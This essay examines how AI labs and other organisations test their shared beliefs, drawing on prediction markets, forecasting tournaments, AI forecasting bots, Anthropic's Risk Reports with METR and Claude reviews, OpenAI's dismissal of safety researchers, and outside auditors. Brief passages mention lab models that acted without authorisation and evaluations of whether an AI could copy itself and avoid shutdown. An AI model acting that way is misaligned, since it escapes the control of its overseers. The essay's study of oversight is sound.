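A company can also use an internal prediction market to look for hidden doubters. Employees trade shares that pay one unit of play money if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share in "the product will launch by June" trades at 0.46, the price implies a 46% chance that it will. An employee who thinks the chance is 20% can profit by selling, without having to voice that doubt in a meeting.

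In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, identified in a 2013 draft of the paper as Koch Industries. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than the company expert's. With only 13 weeks of data, the p-value was 0.104, so the advantage could have been luck. The markets at Google and Koch also beat the forecasts of the specialists who helped write the questions.

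Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that Google's internal prediction market was too optimistic. When a question had two possible answers, a share in the one that was better for the company cost 0.46 on average, but their figures imply that this answer was right only about 20% of the time. Across all the questions whose outcomes they could rank, optimistic outcomes were overpriced by 10 percentage points. New employees were the most optimistic. A 2% rise in Google's stock also raised the market's price for good news by 3 to 4 points for a day or two.

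The optimism essentially disappeared over the two and a half years of data. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that experienced and successful traders bet against it, while losing traders tended to quit. Koch's market, on events outside the company such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias from the start. People may be better calibrated about what they can't control, or Koch may have chosen its 57 traders well.

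At Google, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they bet optimistically. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. The best people to ask when a lab's next model will be ready may be those who understand the work but aren't on the team.

The 2008 study measured how opinions spread within Google. Employees who shared a room traded most alike, and those on the same floor traded less alike the farther apart they sat. People on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Employees moved desks about every 90 days, and Cowgill and colleagues used these moves to show that the pattern was not due only to Google seating like-minded people together.

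This is some of the best field evidence that colleagues influence one another's forecasts, though it doesn't show whether they were sharing useful information or copying mistakes. Either way, four forecasts from people who work together should count for less than four from people who work apart.

American intelligence agencies ran a larger internal market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with 99 forecasts in 41 expert reports and found that the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth on average. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts had to convert these into probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, so the study may have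 measured the analysts' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

Organizations may not use a method even when it tests well. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies struggled to include crowd forecasts in their analysis, even after paying to develop two systems for producing them. Companies have also been slow to adopt prediction markets. A market can embarrass managers, though that is sometimes useful. At Google, a senior executive admitted to the whole company that traders had correctly expected the company to keep missing a hiring target. The executive then changed the plan, and the company met the target that quarter.

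An internal prediction market can't correct an error that all its traders share, because nobody will bet against it. Outsiders could bet against it, but a lab won't let them trade on its secrets, and Google kept its most confidential projects off even its internal market. Markets also don't work for a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect winnings.

### Months of argument about AI risk

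When no event will settle a question soon, the two sides can at least find out why they disagree. The 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another over several months, but hardly anyone changed their mind. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive version, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their dispute and agree on evidence that would settle it. Eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical spent eight weeks reading, talking and questioning each other. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from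 AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The remaining gap is large. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the groups expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.

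The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how quickly the world can change, and the events of the next few years provide little evidence about that.

The exercise did not bring the groups to agreement, but it showed that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Each side could explain the other's arguments and still rejected them. Eight weeks of conversation supplied arguments but little new evidence, so neither group's refusal to change its mind shows that its belief has drifted. The most useful part for a lab would be the list of questions, which its staff and a panel of sceptics could both answer.

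### AI systems as forecasters

Getting an outside forecast from a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters at a small fraction of the price.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly runs a competition, FutureEval, between AI bots and ten of its professional forecasters. The table shows how a team of the ten best bots scored against the professionals. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

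| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap between the two teams. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, Metaculus had reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the professionals' lead. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so choosing good bots still matters.

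Some of the bots' accuracy on other tests may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, includes questions that prediction markets have already priced. *The copier line* reports that none of 527 entrants demonstrably beat the market price they were shown. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same concern, though the company sells human forecasts and so competes with the bots. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it doesn't help with a question about a lab's unreleased model, which has no public price.

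AI forecasters also have known weaknesses on the questions that matter most here. According to Alexander, systems tested about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Like human superforecasters, AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Early in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

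It is less clear whether these systems count as outsiders. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical one as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good program is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model, but only when the model is already strong. Most of the ability therefore comes from the labs. Bots built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so combining forecasts from many copies of Claude adds little to the forecast from one.

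An AI model has no financial or social ties to the company that trains it, but the company could choose training that favours its own view of AI. The model's forecasts could then repeat that view while appearing to confirm it. There is little sign of this so far in forecasts of capabilities, where AI models have predicted slower progress than lab leaders have. It would be much harder to detect in forecasts about safety, because few forecasting questions about safety get a clear answer and a lab trains its models on how to discuss the subject.

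A lab can show these systems confidential information, which gives them an advantage over any human panel. It could give a model the internal test results without the staff's conclusions, ask for a forecast and compare it with what the staff wrote. It could also put the same questions to a rival's model, if it trusts the rival with the data, or to a model with public weights running on its own computers. If each company's model consistently gave the most favourable forecasts about its own maker, that would be a good reason not to treat a lab's own model as an outsider.

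## Checks on shared beliefs now in use at AI labs

Most red teams at AI labs attack models. They try to make a model ignore its instructions or help with a weapon, for example, and the lab fixes the problems they find. Few people have the job of challenging the conclusions the lab draws from these tests. METR noticed flaws in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff because it was reviewing Anthropic's argument, whereas a model red team could have worked on Claude Opus 4.6 for a year without noticing them.

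Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has the same emphasis. One of its goals is an internal red team that finds more ways around a model's safeguards than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme. The policy also calls for staff to look for weaknesses in the company's risk assessments, but sets no comparable target.

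To judge a check on a lab's beliefs, it helps to know who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker may see, who can edit or block the findings, and what must happen if the checker disagrees. These conditions affect how likely the checker is to object when the lab is wrong, and so how much an outsider should conclude from hearing no objection.

### Challenge from inside the company

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. It asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team to criticise the report, and published both reviews. Anthropic wrote that the report's main team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. The team thought more time might have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

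The stress-testing team acted as a belief red team. Anthropic hired its members, so they probably share some of their colleagues' assumptions. But they could read passages the company withheld from the public and comment on whether it should have withheld them.

The stakes were low, however, because Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold at which its policy would depend on such a report. The pilot shows that Anthropic will publish an internal disagreement, which few organisations do, but it does not show that Anthropic would delay a product because of one.

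Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's specialists draft it, and colleagues look for faulty methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the report is good enough. They send it, along with the colleagues' criticisms, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already creates, so in all other cases a critic has to persuade the two executives.

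Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. This guards against one of the failures in assessing Iraq's aluminium tubes, when specialists at other agencies could not check most of the CIA's reports. Having 200 readers is useful for finding mistakes, because only one of them has to notice. If each had an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw and saying so, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. Averaging their estimates of a risk would add little, because colleagues' errors are correlated.

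Anthropic also used an AI reviewer for its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed it in the report. Claude began the review by stating its own conflict of interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also includes a review by Claude.

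Claude could probably search more of the company's records than any human outsider, but it is hardly independent, since Anthropic trained it and wrote its instructions. Anthropic could test how well Claude reviews drafts by planting 20 known errors and omissions in old ones and counting how many it finds. A later review that reported no problems would be fairly reassuring if Claude had found 15 of the 20, but would mean almost nothing if it had found two.

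In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in recent cybersecurity tests, and added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Trusting those arguments less after being surprised was sensible, and a group in the kind of denial that Bénabou describes would have found a way to avoid it.

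### Outside review on the lab's terms

METR published the terms of its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, which makes that review unusually easy to judge. METR writes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for such work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

Anthropic showed METR much that the public did not see, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. For an earlier review, it had shown METR five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions.

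Anthropic checked METR's text before publication because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. But Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, a power METR hopes to eliminate from future agreements.

Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made it harder for Anthropic to use its veto over publication to hide an unfavourable result. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's claim is wrong, and that a reviewer would object to 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. A favourable review should lower the outsider's estimate to 5%, even if the lab would have blocked an unfavourable one. If the lab blocks every unfavourable review, and the outsider knows that a review took place, silence should raise the estimate to 67%. If the outsider knows only that the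 lab commissions reviews half the time, silence should raise it only to 29%. A lab that can keep the existence of a review secret can therefore hide an unfavourable result with much less damage to its credibility.

A veto over publication can also do harm without being used, if reviewers soften a draft to make sure it is published. METR published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so if its reviewers softened the draft, they still left that criticism in.

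The published terms did not require Anthropic to act on METR's objections. METR sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, and METR expected it to correct its summary of the survey. But customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for months, so the review came too late to affect the model's release.

The Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter terms for future reviewers. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice. They receive an almost complete report and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, but it can approve the report before they finish. It says it will try to work toward having reviews done before the board and the Trust consider the report. The policy does not require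 the company to change anything if a reviewer disagrees.

Anthropic has to commission such a review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is a judgment the review is supposed to check. If its staff have drifted towards underestimating their models, an outside review will be less likely.

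The Trust can request a review regardless of what the company believes, but The Next Web reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed one section of that report anyway. In November, Anthropic said that the company as a whole had met the threshold, although it did not think its newest model had. The July version of the policy would require an outside review if Anthropic applies the company-wide finding to the models in its next Risk Report and heavily redacts that report.

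Reviewers also depend on the lab for access, so even an unpaid reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards.

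The order in which people see the evidence also matters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced plans for an independent METR review of incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation, and gave its own explanation of what had gone wrong. The public needed some explanation quickly, but a reviewer who has read the lab's diagnosis may find it hard to think of another. When the stakes allow, a lab could hold back its conclusions until the reviewer has written down theirs, much as the groups measuring the muon's magnetism finished their analyses before comparing results.

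Disclosure can be useful even when no one is obliged to respond to it, because critics the lab did not choose can at least work with what it publishes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

### Dissent and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see more than most outside reviewers, but their employer can dismiss them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later the researchers denied this in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired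 Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found clear violations, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

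Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident involving its AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

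Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people it found more agreeable. Or they could have followed the rules as they understood them, while OpenAI sincerely believed they had broken them. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

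The researchers also wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before. The researchers were in a dispute with OpenAI and had just stopped working with these colleagues, so an anonymous survey of the remaining staff would be better evidence. But dismissals can silence colleagues even if the company acted properly.

Even a small drop in employees' willingness to speak up could matter. If fear cut each of the 200 employees' chance of noticing a flaw and reporting it from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that anyone would report it would fall from 87% to 18%. An outsider would see no difference, because the same number of people would still be reading the report.

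Outside checks would also be weaker if employees were afraid to talk to reviewers. METR's review at Anthropic depended partly on staff answering its questions, and a reviewer can't easily tell what a nervous employee has left out. Anthropic set up a shared Slack channel where a small METR team could discuss the confidential material with staff. A channel like this makes it clearer to employees what they are allowed to say.

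In its policy, Anthropic promises anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and contracts that do not stop people from raising safety concerns. The board receives a quarterly update on reports that the company may have broken the policy. These protections mainly help someone who has seen a broken rule. An engineer who thinks the company followed every rule but still underestimated a risk has no violation to report, but could use the forum for safety suggestions that Anthropic describes among its voluntary commitments, or try to persuade the executives by criticising the draft Risk Report.

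OpenAI has also split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Moving assessors closer to the people who build the models could give them better information, but it could also make it harder for them to deliver an unwelcome verdict. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the seven members of that team elsewhere. Their job had been to promote OpenAI's mission, so this probably removed less of a check than splitting up the risk group did.

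### Outside auditors

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

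Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal notes that it has no penalty for missing a date.

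The companies will hire their own auditors, which could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy warns against using reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. A large accounting firm would meet that standard but might know little about AI, while a specialist firm would know more but might have only AI companies as clients. METR avoids the problem of fees, but as a small nonprofit it could not easily audit six companies year-round.

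The auditors' contracts will presumably settle what they may see and publish. Even if the terms are generous, the auditors might never examine a lab's beliefs, because their task is to monitor models. An auditor could confirm that a safety committee met, read the test results and signed the form, without asking whether the committee's risk estimate was sound. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review with this limit, covering whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

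The companies could make the new audits more useful by having the auditor pick one important conclusion each year and try to refute it. The auditor would need the raw evidence behind the conclusion and permission to publish the result, and the board would have to respond to it in writing.

The table compares the checks at three labs. A dash means unknown, not absent.

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
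|---|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge to conclusions | Stress-testing team, staff criticism of Risk Reports, reviews by Claude | Safety committees and an advisory group | — |
| Outside review | METR reviewed parts of two Risk Reports | METR investigated an incident | — |
| METR model evaluations in partnership | 5 | 9 | None listed |
| Must a disagreement change the decision? | No | — | — |
| Outside auditor due by 31 December | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Google |

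Two of METR's evaluations covered models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the table counts each of them twice. The evaluations test models, so a lab with many of them may still have few checks on its own conclusions.

### Forecasts and scores

A lab can also test its beliefs by recording predictions and scoring them later. Anthropic's policy does not require this. Each Risk Report must look back at changes in the company's safety practices, decisions to use new models internally and goals the company failed to meet, but it does not have to assess whether earlier estimates were right. The policy also does not call for forecasting contests, prediction markets or outside forecasts of the company's progress.

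Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and promises to grade its progress against them. This is useful, but it mostly tests whether the company did what it planned. A lab could meet every goal while being badly wrong about how fast AI is improving or how dangerous it is.

Labs may run forecasting contests privately. Google ran a prediction market for years, so a technology company can sustain one. The LEAP panel has included twenty people from five big AI companies, so outsiders will eventually be able to score some employees' forecasts, but twenty people across five companies are too few to represent the staff of any one lab.

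Anthropic's survey of 16 staff asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, which is close to a scorable forecast. If staff had answered with percentages, the company could have scored them three months later. If the answer turned out to be no, someone who had said 1% would have a Brier score of 0.0001 (lower is better), and someone who had said 45% would have a score of 0.20. The survey put both answers in the same category, so they would look equally good. METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, to make the survey better evidence about risk. That change would also have let Anthropic learn whose judgment to trust next time.

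Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated research takes account of expected as well as observed progress, so forecasts already affect which rules apply to the company. Anthropic could publish the expectation behind its November announcement as a number, such as how much its models' scores on its version of the Epoch AI index will rise by the end of 2027. It could also state the lowest result that would be consistent with that expectation.
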